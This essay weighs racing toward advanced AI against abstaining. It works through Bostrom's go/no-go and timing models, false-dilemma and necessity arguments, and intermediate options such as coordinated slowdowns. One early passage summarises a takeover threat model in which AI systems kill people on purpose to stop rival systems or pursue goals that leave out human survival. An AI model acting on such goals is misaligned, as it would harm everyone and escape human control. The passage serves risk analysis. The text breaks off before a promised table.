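# Options between racing ahead with advanced AI and abstaining from it

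## The claim that every choice about AI carries extinction risk

Many of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies aim to build systems that equal people at nearly every kind of mental work, and then systems that far surpass them. Many researchers, and some of the companies' chief executives, think such systems could cause human extinction. One response is never to build them. Defenders of rapid development reply that this is dangerous too, because advanced AI might reduce threats humanity already faces, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. How far their reply supports building advanced AI quickly depends on what other options exist.

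### General AI, superintelligence and two kinds of risk

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks and can act with little supervision. Definitions differ on which people to compare it with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. By either standard, a system that is superhuman at many tasks can still fall short of general AI because it is weak at others.

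Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Genewein and colleagues use an even stricter definition, under which the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, is not superintelligent because its superhuman ability is limited to one domain.

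AI risk here means the chance that developing or deploying advanced AI itself causes human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes two ways this could happen. AI systems able to disempower humanity might kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them from building competing systems, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. The paper reports that many experts put the probability at around 10%. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task. These figures are judgements, since nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

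Background risk is the chance of human extinction from causes other than advanced AI over a stated period. The period matters because background risk builds up each year, whereas people usually quote AI risk as a single chance tied to the technology's arrival. A hypothetical annual risk of 0.1% comes to about 1% over a decade and about 9.5% over a century. Background risk includes only extinction, so a war that killed billions of people but left survivors would not count. The actual size of the nuclear and biological dangers is a separate, contested question.

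### The no-zero-risk objection

The argument against abstaining, which means never developing general AI or superintelligence, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Background risk is above zero.
2. Advanced AI could lower background risk.
3. Abstaining forgoes that reduction.
4. Therefore an AI risk above zero cannot, by itself, rule out building advanced AI.

This is the no-zero-risk objection. Its first premise is hard to deny while nuclear arsenals exist. The second is harder to establish, since it concerns the protective benefit of AI, the amount by which AI would reduce background risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that humanity faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and that superintelligent AI could identify, neutralize or solve such threats where unaided humans cannot. The premise holds only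 for AI that works as its makers intend, and the word "could" leaves open how likely and how large the benefit is. A premise this limited is enough to support the modest conclusion in line 4, but not a stronger one.

Prominent critics of the AI race accept that the limit on acceptable extinction risk must be above zero. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse. But Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a risk of 10<sup>-30</sup>, because crossing a street is far more dangerous than that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and has given his own as 2%. He relies on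 a version of the no-zero-risk objection, reasoning that many other things threaten to wipe humanity out and that the hope of AI preventing them is worth a risk of that size.

Häggström does not give his own limit as a number, but he places it far below the present level of AI risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the total chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

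Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization in California, call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They compare it with risks in the nuclear industry and other fields, where societies adopt stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Their argument is about how much risk to accept and on what terms. It does not require perfect safety, so the objection that every choice carries some extinction risk does not refute it.

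### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to AI risk, makes the strongest recent case for this claim. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories", with no safe baseline. If nobody builds superintelligence, people will keep dying of disease and old age, and humanity will still face an existential risk that he expects to grow as other powerful technologies emerge. Building it would add new dangers from AI but give people a chance to remove many of the existing ones. An aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues what people want it to, might help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons.

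For this reason Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that critics of AI development often make. A person who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed. He instead compares the choice about AI to the one facing a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but rising risk of death each day. Bypass surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but could give the patient many healthy years if it succeeds.

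The analogy fits an individual much better than a species. Ageing kills every person but has not ended humanity, as a failed launch of superintelligence would. Bostrom sets this difference aside by adopting a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for later work an impersonal perspective, which would also count the generations that might follow. The essayist Nicholas Decker embraces the implication in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that extinction only rearranges deaths that were going to happen anyway. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, objects that many living people care about future generations and that the calculation gives this preference no weight.

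Häggström also objects that a heart patient consents to surgery, whereas the developers of superintelligence would put everyone at risk, whether or not they had agreed. He concedes that giving each person on Earth a veto would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not address consent.

Bostrom says the patient in the surgical case should consider, among other things, the chance that a more skilful surgeon will become available. A patient who can wait for one has an option besides having surgery now or refusing it, which counts against using the case as an argument for haste.

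### The go/no-go calculation

Bostrom begins with a simple go/no-go model. He assumes that people alive today have on average 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). He also assumes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, a person could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

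Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching now yields 1,400 expected years with probability 1 − *x*, and no years otherwise. It therefore raises expected lifespan if

(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. On these assumptions a person who wanted only to maximize expected years of life would accept a 90% chance of universal death, since the remaining 10% is worth 140 years on average.

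The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Launching immediately is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> · *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> · *m*<sub>0</sub>).

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the annual mortality hazard (roughly, the chance of dying in a given year) before general AI, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the hazard after a successful launch. The weights *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are the quality of a year of life before and after. A person who faces a constant hazard *m* can expect to live 1/*m* more years, so life without AI is worth *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub> and life after a successful launch is worth *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>. The condition is therefore that (1 − *x*) × *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> must exceed *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>.

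*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these thresholds for the highest acceptable AI risk:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Quality of life unchanged | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The arithmetic is sound, and even the lowest figure is well above most estimates of AI risk. But the 97% comes almost entirely from the assumed cure for ageing, and protection against nuclear war or pandemics contributes very little. In Bostrom's formula, the current hazard, *m*<sub>0</sub>, is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If superintelligence did nothing for ageing or quality of life and only abolished a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the illustrative figure used above, the hazard would fall to 2.4%. The highest acceptable AI risk would then be 1 − 2.4/2.5, or 4%, which is less than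 half of the 10% that many experts estimate. Someone who also valued future generations would need a different calculation, because the loss from extinction, whether caused by AI or something else, would then include far more than the lives of people now living.

Averaging life-years over the population also hides who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch, instead of the chance that everyone does. Read that way, the model favours a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the surviving 3% can live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Many people who might accept a gamble with the same odds for everyone would reject that plan.

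Other assumptions give very different limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs extinction against economic growth, finds a one-off extinction risk at the moment of AI takeover acceptable only below 0.28%. The model's hypothetical social planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The gap between 0.28% and 97% reflects disagreement about what AI would bring and how to value it. Both limits are above zero, so both are consistent with the objection that no choice has zero risk, but they would lead to opposite decisions about a 10% risk from AI.

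### What the objection leaves open

Bostrom's inequality compares only two options, launching now and never launching. If AI risk today is 50%, launching now is worth 700 expected years and abstaining is worth 40, so launching easily passes the test. But if a further period of safety work could lower the risk to 30%, launching after it would be worth 980 expected years, before subtracting the losses from people who die during the wait. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts and how much it lowers the risk, and the inequality includes neither.

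Immediately after presenting the formula, Bostrom says that it treats the choice as binary and that the real decision may be about timing, since slower development or later deployment could make general AI safer. The rest of his paper is mostly models of how long to wait, and it ends without endorsing any particular policy. Decker's essay keeps the choice binary, but concludes only that humanity should develop general AI, despite substantial risk, if the only alternative is to stop AI entirely.

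The no-zero-risk objection therefore succeeds against anyone who holds that AI must carry no extinction risk, or who treats abstaining as safe. It does not show that racing, which means developing general AI as fast as competition and resources allow, is the best course. To show that, its defenders would have to compare racing with every serious alternative, including intermediate options that are neither racing nor abstaining.

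Even well-known calls to stop AI development are often proposals of this intermediate kind. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. It had over 50,000 signatories, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement and so is not a neutral party, reported on an accompanying US poll in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. In that poll, 64% of respondents held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which is plainly different from abstaining forever. Scher and colleagues likewise propose a halt that might last for decades, would preserve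 access to current AI applications, and would end once developers could proceed without catastrophic risk.

Replies to the case for racing fall into three groups. The first is slower or conditional development, on the view that general AI may be worth having but its risks should be lowered before it arrives. The second is narrow and defensive technology, such as AI systems for designing vaccines, which would provide much of the protective benefit without general intelligence. The third is targeted mitigation of nuclear and biological dangers, through measures such as arms control and disease surveillance, which would leave less background risk for general AI to remove. A government could pursue all three at once without permanently giving up general AI.

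## When a third option defeats the argument

A defender of racing can try to extend the no-zero-risk objection as follows. Humanity must either race to general AI or abstain from it. Abstaining is more dangerous, because it leaves all the background risk in place. Humanity should therefore race. The conclusion follows from the premises, but critics reply that the first premise is false because humanity has other options.

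### What a critic has to show

Logicians call an argument that overlooks options in this way a false dilemma. Fallacy Files' *The Black-or-White Fallacy*, an entry in an online guide to fallacies, locates the fault in an either/or premise that leaves out alternatives. Tomić (2021), in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*, warns against confusing a false dilemma, which is an argument, with a false dichotomy, which is only a false statement. (In Tomić's stricter vocabulary, the argument for racing would be an "unsound disjunctive syllogism", a valid argument with an incomplete either/or premise.)

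To defeat the argument, a critic has to find another option that is both available and better than racing. Showing that racing and abstaining are not the only options is easy, but it does not settle what humanity should do. Humanity could, for example, build general AI slowly while doing no safety research. This would delay any protective benefit without making AI safer, so a defender of racing could add it to the list of options and reject it too.

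A third option does not have to be free of risk to defeat the argument. Palomar College's *False Dilemma*, a teaching page, describes the standard reply as "going between the horns", or finding an unstated alternative with no undesirable consequences. Someone who defends racing on the grounds that no option is free of risk cannot demand that much. The page also notes that some dilemmas are real, and the choice between racing and abstaining would be one if every alternative to racing were worse or out of reach.

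### Proportionate but unnecessary

Philosophers who write about self-defence and war have studied a similar requirement in detail. A lesser-evil justification permits someone to cause harm in order to prevent a greater harm. McMahan writes in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* that, on the common view, harming an innocent person to protect others is proportionate only if it prevents substantially more harm than it inflicts. Nearly every justification for harming must also meet a necessity condition, which rules out a harm if a less harmful means would achieve the same end.

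McMahan gives the example of a soldier on the unjust side of a war who is about to launch a weapon that will kill 1,000 soldiers on the just side. Those soldiers can stop him with either of two weapons, both certain to work. One causes an injury from which he will soon recover, and the other leaves him in pain for life. Lifelong pain for one attacker is proportionate to saving 1,000 lives, but inflicting it would still be wrong because the milder weapon would also stop him. Thomas Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, describes parallel conditions for going to war. A war is wrong if its destruction is excessive relative to its benefits, or if diplomacy could have secured those benefits.

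The go/no-go formula in Bostrom's paper resembles a test of proportionality, because it compares launching superintelligence with never launching it. An option can pass that test without being necessary. Even if racing prevented far more deaths than it risked, it would be hard to justify if vaccines and arms control could prevent as many at much less risk.

A third option may be safer but less effective. Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, considers a defender who can stop a lethal attacker by shooting her dead, with a 90% chance of success, or by disarming her and breaking a rib, with a 50% chance. A rule that always required the least harmful method would make him disarm her even if that had only a 10% chance of working, while a rule that always allowed the most effective method would let him kill her even if disarming had an 85% chance. Lazar rejects both rules and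 compares the options in pairs, asking whether the extra harm one option averts justifies the extra harm it inflicts. Suppose one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second fails the test because it inflicts five more units of harm to avert only four more.

Harm from AI still has to be necessary, even if the people AI would endanger are also the people it would protect. Defenders of racing might object that this overlap makes these standards too strict for AI, and McMahan does treat harming someone to spare that same person a greater harm as the least controversial case.

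A more serious limit is that the necessity condition only compares means to the same end. Disease surveillance is an alternative to general AI for lowering the chance of extinction, but not for curing ageing, and Bostrom's 97% threshold depends on such a cure. The false-dilemma charge therefore answers the argument from background risk most directly. Against someone who would race for longer lives or greater wealth, a critic must also weigh what the alternative would give up.

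### Lessons from environmental policy

Mary O'Brien, a botanist who spent years looking for alternatives to pesticides and other toxic substances, wanted regulators to compare options first. O'Brien (1993), in *Risk Assessment in the Northern Rockies*, complained that US agencies used risk assessment to decide how much damage to permit instead of working out how little damage people could do. She called her approach alternatives assessment. According to the publisher's summary of her later book on the subject, its premise is that damage to health or the environment is unacceptable if there are reasonable alternatives.

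*Making Good Decisions* (1995), an article by Peter Montague based largely on O'Brien's ideas, applies the approach to a town that plans to burn its waste. A risk assessor calculates that the incinerator will harm only one in a million people living nearby, and officials declare it acceptable. Nobody has asked whether the town could recycle some of the waste, or separate the toxic materials and bury the rest. Montague says the town should first list such alternatives and then compare the risks and benefits of each. He points out that the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 already requires agencies to examine all reasonable alternatives before making certain decisions.

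Much of the debate about acceptable AI risk takes the form that O'Brien criticized. Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2% and Bostrom's 97% are both limits on the acceptable risk of going ahead, but neither shows that going ahead is the best choice. Even a 1% risk of extinction would be too high if another route offered the same benefits at 0.1%.

Avoiding one risk often increases another, so Montague's summary of the approach, "No risk is acceptable if it is avoidable", is too simple. *Risk versus Risk*, Graham and Wiener's 1995 collection of case studies, gives the example of bans on dangerous chemicals that lead manufacturers to use even riskier substitutes. Their method, risk tradeoff analysis, compares the reduction in a target risk with any increase in countervailing risks, the new dangers that a protective measure creates. Extinction caused by AI is a countervailing risk of building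 general AI to prevent pandemics. Delaying general AI to make it safer creates the risk that a pandemic or nuclear war will come first.

*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) illustrates the method with car airbags. US regulators reported in 1997 that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives but killed 32 children. Making the airbags less powerful would spare some children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could protect both groups better, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" improvement. Many intermediate options for AI resemble the less powerful airbag, since they carry less AI risk than racing but also remove less background risk. Choosing between them and racing requires estimating both differences. Wiener recommends making the reduction in the target risk exceed the increase in countervailing risks by as much as possible, after allowing for the cost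 of the analysis itself, rather than ignoring side effects or refusing to tolerate any.

### Comparing total extinction risk

A simple model can make this comparison for AI. Let *b* be the background risk over a chosen period if nobody builds general AI. Racing carries an AI risk of *a*<sub>R</sub> and, if humanity survives it, cuts the background risk by a fraction *r*. A third option secures a share *s* of that cut, at an AI risk of *a*<sub>T</sub>. The total risk of extinction is then:

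- abstaining: *b*
- racing: *a*<sub>R</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>R</sub>)(1 − *r*)*b*
- the third option: *a*<sub>T</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>T</sub>)(1 − *sr*)*b*

The factors (1 − *a*<sub>R</sub>) and (1 − *a*<sub>T</sub>) appear because a war or pandemic can end humanity only if AI has not already done so. When AI risk is small, these factors are close to 1 and can be left out. Subtracting the total for the third option from the total for racing then shows that the third option is safer if

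*a*<sub>R</sub> − *a*<sub>T</sub> > (1 − *s*) · *r* · *b*.

The left side is the extra AI risk that comes with racing, and the right side is the extra background risk that racing removes. This is Lazar's comparison of extra harm inflicted with extra harm averted, applied to the probability of extinction. By the same approximation, the third option is safer than abstaining if

*a*<sub>T</sub> < *s* · *r* · *b*.

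Suppose that racing would remove 80% of the background risk (*r* = 0.8), and that the third option would secure half of that reduction (*s* = 0.5) at an AI risk of 0.5%. These numbers are hypothetical. The exact formulas give the following totals for three combinations of background risk and AI risk:

| Background risk | AI risk from racing | Total if racing | Total if abstaining | Total with third option |
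|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2% | 5.9% | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| 20% | 12% | 15.5% | 20.0% | 12.4% |

When background risk is 3% and racing carries a 10% AI risk, racing removes at most 2.4 percentage points of background risk and adds 10 points of AI risk. Abstaining is therefore much safer than racing, and a critic could defeat the argument without a third option. The third option still helps by answering the complaint that abstaining gives up the protective benefit. To be safer than abstaining, it must provide a little over a fifth of that benefit.

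When background risk is 20% and racing carries only a 2% AI risk, racing is clearly the safest course. The third option is assumed to be available and is safer than abstaining, but it doesn't defeat the argument because it secures only half of the protective benefit. It would need to secure about 91% to match racing.

The bottom row is where considering only two options gives the wrong answer. Racing is safer than abstaining, but the third option is safer than both. With a background risk of 20%, this happens when the AI risk from racing is between about 9% and 17%. With a background risk of 3%, the range is only about 1.7% to 2.4%. Such a range exists whenever the third option is safer than abstaining.

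Near the lower end of the range, the verdict may also depend on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. If background risk is 20% and racing carries a 7% AI risk, the total is 10.7%, slightly below the 12.4% for the third option. But compared with the third option, racing adds 6.5 percentage points of AI risk to lower the total by less than two. Someone who thinks causing a disaster needs a stronger justification than failing to prevent one could reasonably choose the third option.

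The model counts only extinction and uses a single figure for each risk, although the risks could change over time. The share *s* could even be negative. Bostrom warns that specialized AI systems just short of general AI might make bioweapons easier to produce, so a long wait at that stage could raise background risk above its level without AI. This would favour racing, or a different intermediate option that stopped well before such systems existed.

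### Available to whom

The available options depend on who is choosing, since no single person or organization chooses for humanity. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls when general AI arrives, and that the ideal timing may be impossible to achieve, or possible only through methods that could make the timing much worse.

A company that is ahead of its competitors can use some of its lead to pause for extra safety work without anyone's permission, but only until a competitor catches up. Bostrom estimates that any lead today amounts to a few months. A government can require domestic AI companies to meet safety standards and pay for vaccines and disease surveillance, but it cannot regulate companies abroad. Several governments together could suspend large training runs and send inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle.

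The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in ordinary regulation, where choosing an alternative can require a different decision-maker. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Tradeoffs* describes how a US congressional subcommittee that allocates spending typically compares only the programmes within its own jurisdiction, even when others might be relevant.

The numbers in the inequality also depend on which agent is deciding. For a single company, *a*<sub>T</sub> is the AI risk the world would face if that company slowed down, given its rivals' response. How they would respond is an empirical question. If they kept racing, *a*<sub>T</sub> would be close to *a*<sub>R</sub>, and it could be higher if they were more reckless than the company. The world would also still get most of the protective benefit of racing, so *s* would be close to 1. Both sides of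 the inequality would then be close to zero, and the company's decision would depend mainly on whether it was more careful than its rivals.

A company can therefore have a reason to race even when racing is a bad choice for humanity. That reason comes from its competitors' behaviour and has little to do with nuclear war or pandemics. An argument that starts from the dangers humanity faces and ends with what one company should do switches from humanity's choice to the company's. Humanity's options include what governments and companies could do together, while an argument about one company must show what that company's own decision would change.

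The agent must also have reason to know about the option. Lazar imagines a defender who shoots an attacker without knowing that a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them. The shooting still counts as necessary, because a reasonable person with his evidence would not have known about the button. Knowing that some harmless way of stopping an attacker almost always exists doesn't help a defender who cannot tell what it is. A critic of racing likewise has to identify a particular alternative and give evidence that it would work.

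### Options that nobody would carry through

Sometimes an agent could complete the best course of action but wouldn't. Philosophers discuss this problem using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, receive mediocre comments and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never does the review, the student will get no offer. The professor could do the review, but if she agreed, she would put it off and never do it.

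Possibilists hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course she could take. Actualists hold that she should decline, because agreeing would lead to the worst outcome. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement to slow AI development could be in the same position. Signing and complying might be best, staying out second best, and signing while running a secret programme worst. If the government would cheat after signing, an actualist would advise it not to sign, and a possibilist would advise it to sign and comply.

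The debate between actualists and possibilists is about an agent's own future choices. The PhilPapers entry *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* says that a person could do whatever she would do if her intentions followed some schedule available to her. One company's intentions do not control its rivals, so even a possibilist need not count a worldwide slowdown among that company's options. Treating it as an option for humanity means extending a definition written for one agent to many governments and companies.

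Possibilism can lead to disaster when people fail to do their part, while actualism seems to let people escape a duty by being unwilling to perform it. Timmerman describes a compromise with a practical "ought" that depends partly on the agent's failings. In this sense, she sometimes ought to do a lesser wrong now to keep herself from doing a worse one later, though the lesser wrong is still wrong. On this view, a company that made a slowdown impossible by refusing to take part could not justify racing by pointing to that impossibility. A company that would slow down if its rivals did would have a better excuse.

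Cohen and Timmerman's *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* also examines securitism, the view that an agent's relevant options are those that the agent's present intentions would be enough to secure. This makes binding commitments important. A government that expects to be tempted to cheat could accept foreign inspectors now, and so gain the option of a slowdown that a promise alone would not secure.

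A practical decision can take into account the chance that an attempt at the third option fails. In the case with a 3% background risk, the total risk is 10.5% for racing and 2.3% for the third option. If a failed attempt led to a more reckless race with an AI risk of 15%, the total would be about 15.5%. The attempt would still be worthwhile if its chance of success were above about 38%. If failure returned everyone to the original race without adding risk, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

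A defender of racing may still dismiss a coordinated slowdown because governments and companies would never comply. But abstaining requires even more restraint, and requires it forever, so the same reasoning would rule it out too. Racing would then win by default, whatever the size of the background risk. The reasoning would also leave some intermediate options open, since a government can stockpile vaccines or monitor disease outbreaks whether or not any AI company slows down.

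## How long to wait: models of timing

The comparison of total extinction risk gave background risk and AI risk one value each, but waiting changes both. Background risk builds up for as long as humanity is exposed to it, while AI risk may fall if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Bostrom calls a danger that builds up with exposure a state risk, and a danger that people take once to leave a vulnerable state a transition risk. His heart patient faces a state risk every day without surgery and a transition risk on the operating table. Models of timing estimate when delaying the transition stops being worthwhile.

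### A rule for when to stop waiting

Bostrom credits the simplest such model to Binder, who published it in 2021. In it, humanity faces a constant background hazard *h*, the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. Humanity can launch superintelligence at any time. A failed launch kills everyone, and a successful one makes humanity safe for good. The only goal is to maximize the chance of reaching that safe state.

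Suppose that AI risk starts at *a*<sub>0</sub> and safety research lowers it at a steady rate *g*, so that a launch after *t* years carries a risk of

*a*(*t*) = *a*<sub>0</sub> · e<sup>−*gt*</sup>.

Humanity survives the wait with probability e<sup>−*ht*</sup> and then survives the launch with probability 1 − *a*(*t*). Its overall chance of success is

*P*(*t*) = e<sup>−*ht*</sup> · (1 − *a*(*t*)).

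Waiting slightly longer reduces the first factor at a proportional rate of *h* and raises the second at a proportional rate of *ga*/(1 − *a*). The chance of success peaks when these rates are equal, which happens when

*a* = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

Under this stopping rule, humanity should wait while AI risk is above *h*/(*g* + *h*) and launch once it falls to that level. If AI risk starts above the threshold, the best wait is (1/*g*) · ln[*a*<sub>0</sub>(*g* + *h*)/*h*] years.

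The table below applies the rule to an initial AI risk of 20% that falls at 10% a year. The inputs are hypothetical.

| Background hazard per year | AI risk at which to launch | Best wait | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 37 years | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 3.9% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 20% |

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a 30-year wait cuts the total risk of extinction from 20% to 3.9%, and about three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from the wait itself. Launching too early adds more risk than launching too late. Launching after 10 years would leave a total risk of 8.3%, compared with 5.0% after 50 years.

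In the model, abstaining is never the best choice. A constant hazard eventually makes extinction certain, so even a very dangerous launch is better than waiting forever. For the same reason, launching immediately is best when safety research makes too little progress. With a hazard of 0.1% and an AI risk of 20%, that means safety improving by less than about 0.4% a year. These conclusions depend on the assumption that nothing except superintelligence will ever lower the background hazard.

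### Extinction or individual death

The 2.5% hazard in the last row is roughly an existing person's yearly chance of dying, the figure used in Bostrom's go/no-go model. Using it in place of a 0.1% hazard of human extinction changes the result from a 30-year wait to an immediate launch, even with the same assumptions about AI.

Anyone arguing for haste therefore has to use "background" in one sense throughout. Those who cite nuclear war and pandemics as threats to humanity need the annual chance that these cause extinction, while those who use the 2.5% figure are arguing for longer lives.

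Under this rule, lowering background risk by other means also lengthens the best wait. When *h* is much smaller than *g*, halving it adds about ln 2/*g* years, or seven years when safety improves at 10% a year. Halving the hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% also reduces the total risk from 3.9% to 2.3%. Vaccines or arms control that achieved this would save lives directly and make it worth waiting longer for a safer launch. Anything that raises the hazard during the wait shortens the best wait and increases the total risk.

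Superintelligence might not remove all background risk. If it removed only 80%, and the goal were to maximize humanity's expected survival time, the threshold for a 0.1% hazard would fall from 1.0% to 0.8% and the best wait would grow by about two years. The best wait depends much more on the size of the hazard than on how much of it AI would remove.

### Waiting to live longer

Bostrom's own timing model maximizes the expected years of life of people alive today. As in his go/no-go model, *m*<sub>0</sub> is annual mortality before a launch (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> is annual mortality after a successful one (1/1,400). Waiting now costs the lives of those who die before the launch. His solution implies launching when AI risk falls to

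*a* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

where *r* is the rate of safety progress. If a successful launch ended mortality altogether (*m*<sub>1</sub> = 0), this would be Binder's rule with individual death in place of extinction. With safety progress that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 18.6%. An initial risk of 20% takes only eight months to fall that far.

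Long waits make sense in this model only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. For an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if progress removes 10% of the risk each year, but 1.7 years if it removes 90%, because most of the risk is soon gone. If progress removes only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because too many people would die waiting for a small improvement.

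Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year, which lengthens the wait by making the distant years of a 1,400-year lifespan count for less. The second assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life before it, which shortens the wait because delay now postpones a better life as well as a longer one. The third gives extra years diminishing value, so ten more years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. This makes people less willing to risk the years they already expect to have. The table shows the results of adding the refinements one at a time.

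| Assumptions | 20% initial risk, falling 10% a year | 50% initial risk, falling 10% a year | 50% initial risk, falling 1% a year | 80% initial risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once | 27.1 years |
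| Extra years also worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

The refinements change the wait by a few years at most when safety improves at 10% a year. They matter far more at 1% a year, where discounting alone lengthens the wait from zero to 29 years.

With all three refinements in place, the model still accepts risks that few people would call safe. Under the assumptions in the bottom row, the risk at the moment of launch is 17.9% in the first column and 58.1% in the last. Binder's rule, with a background hazard of 0.1% and similar safety progress, would keep humanity waiting until the risk had fallen to about 1%. Most of that gap comes from counting individual deaths. (Whether policy should count only the interests of existing people is a separate moral question.)

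### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress before general AI exists, since researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". He divides the time after general AI becomes available into four phases. In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

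At those rates, the first 1.3 years cut the risk nearly in half. The next five years, at 5% a year, remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pauses therefore tend to end when a productive phase ends. If general AI were available today with an initial risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years. With an initial risk of 5% it would be 3.6 months, and with 80% it would be 6.3 years. A pause of 1.3 years would lower a 20% risk only to about 10%.

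Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the period before general AI arrives. In one scenario, it would normally arrive in five years, safety would improve by 5% a year until then, and the initial risk is 20%. In the model, the best strategy is to reach general AI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the initial risk is 80% instead, there is no reason to hurry, and the best time to launch is 2.2 years after general AI would normally have arrived.

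This is the most careful argument for speed in the timing literature, and it supports racing only to build the system, not to deploy it. It also assumes that studying the finished system will yield just as much safety progress if researchers skip the years of preparation. If they need those years to develop tests and monitoring methods, hurrying would reduce the progress that is supposed to justify it. The argument also requires that someone be able to pause before deployment, and a race might not leave the winner time to do so.

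### How mortality during the pause changes its length

If medicine improved without general AI, fewer people would die while waiting for it. Bostrom tests this by changing the mortality rate when general AI becomes available, before anyone deploys it. The table shows the best pause length if general AI were available today and safety progress later slowed to 5% and then 2% a year.

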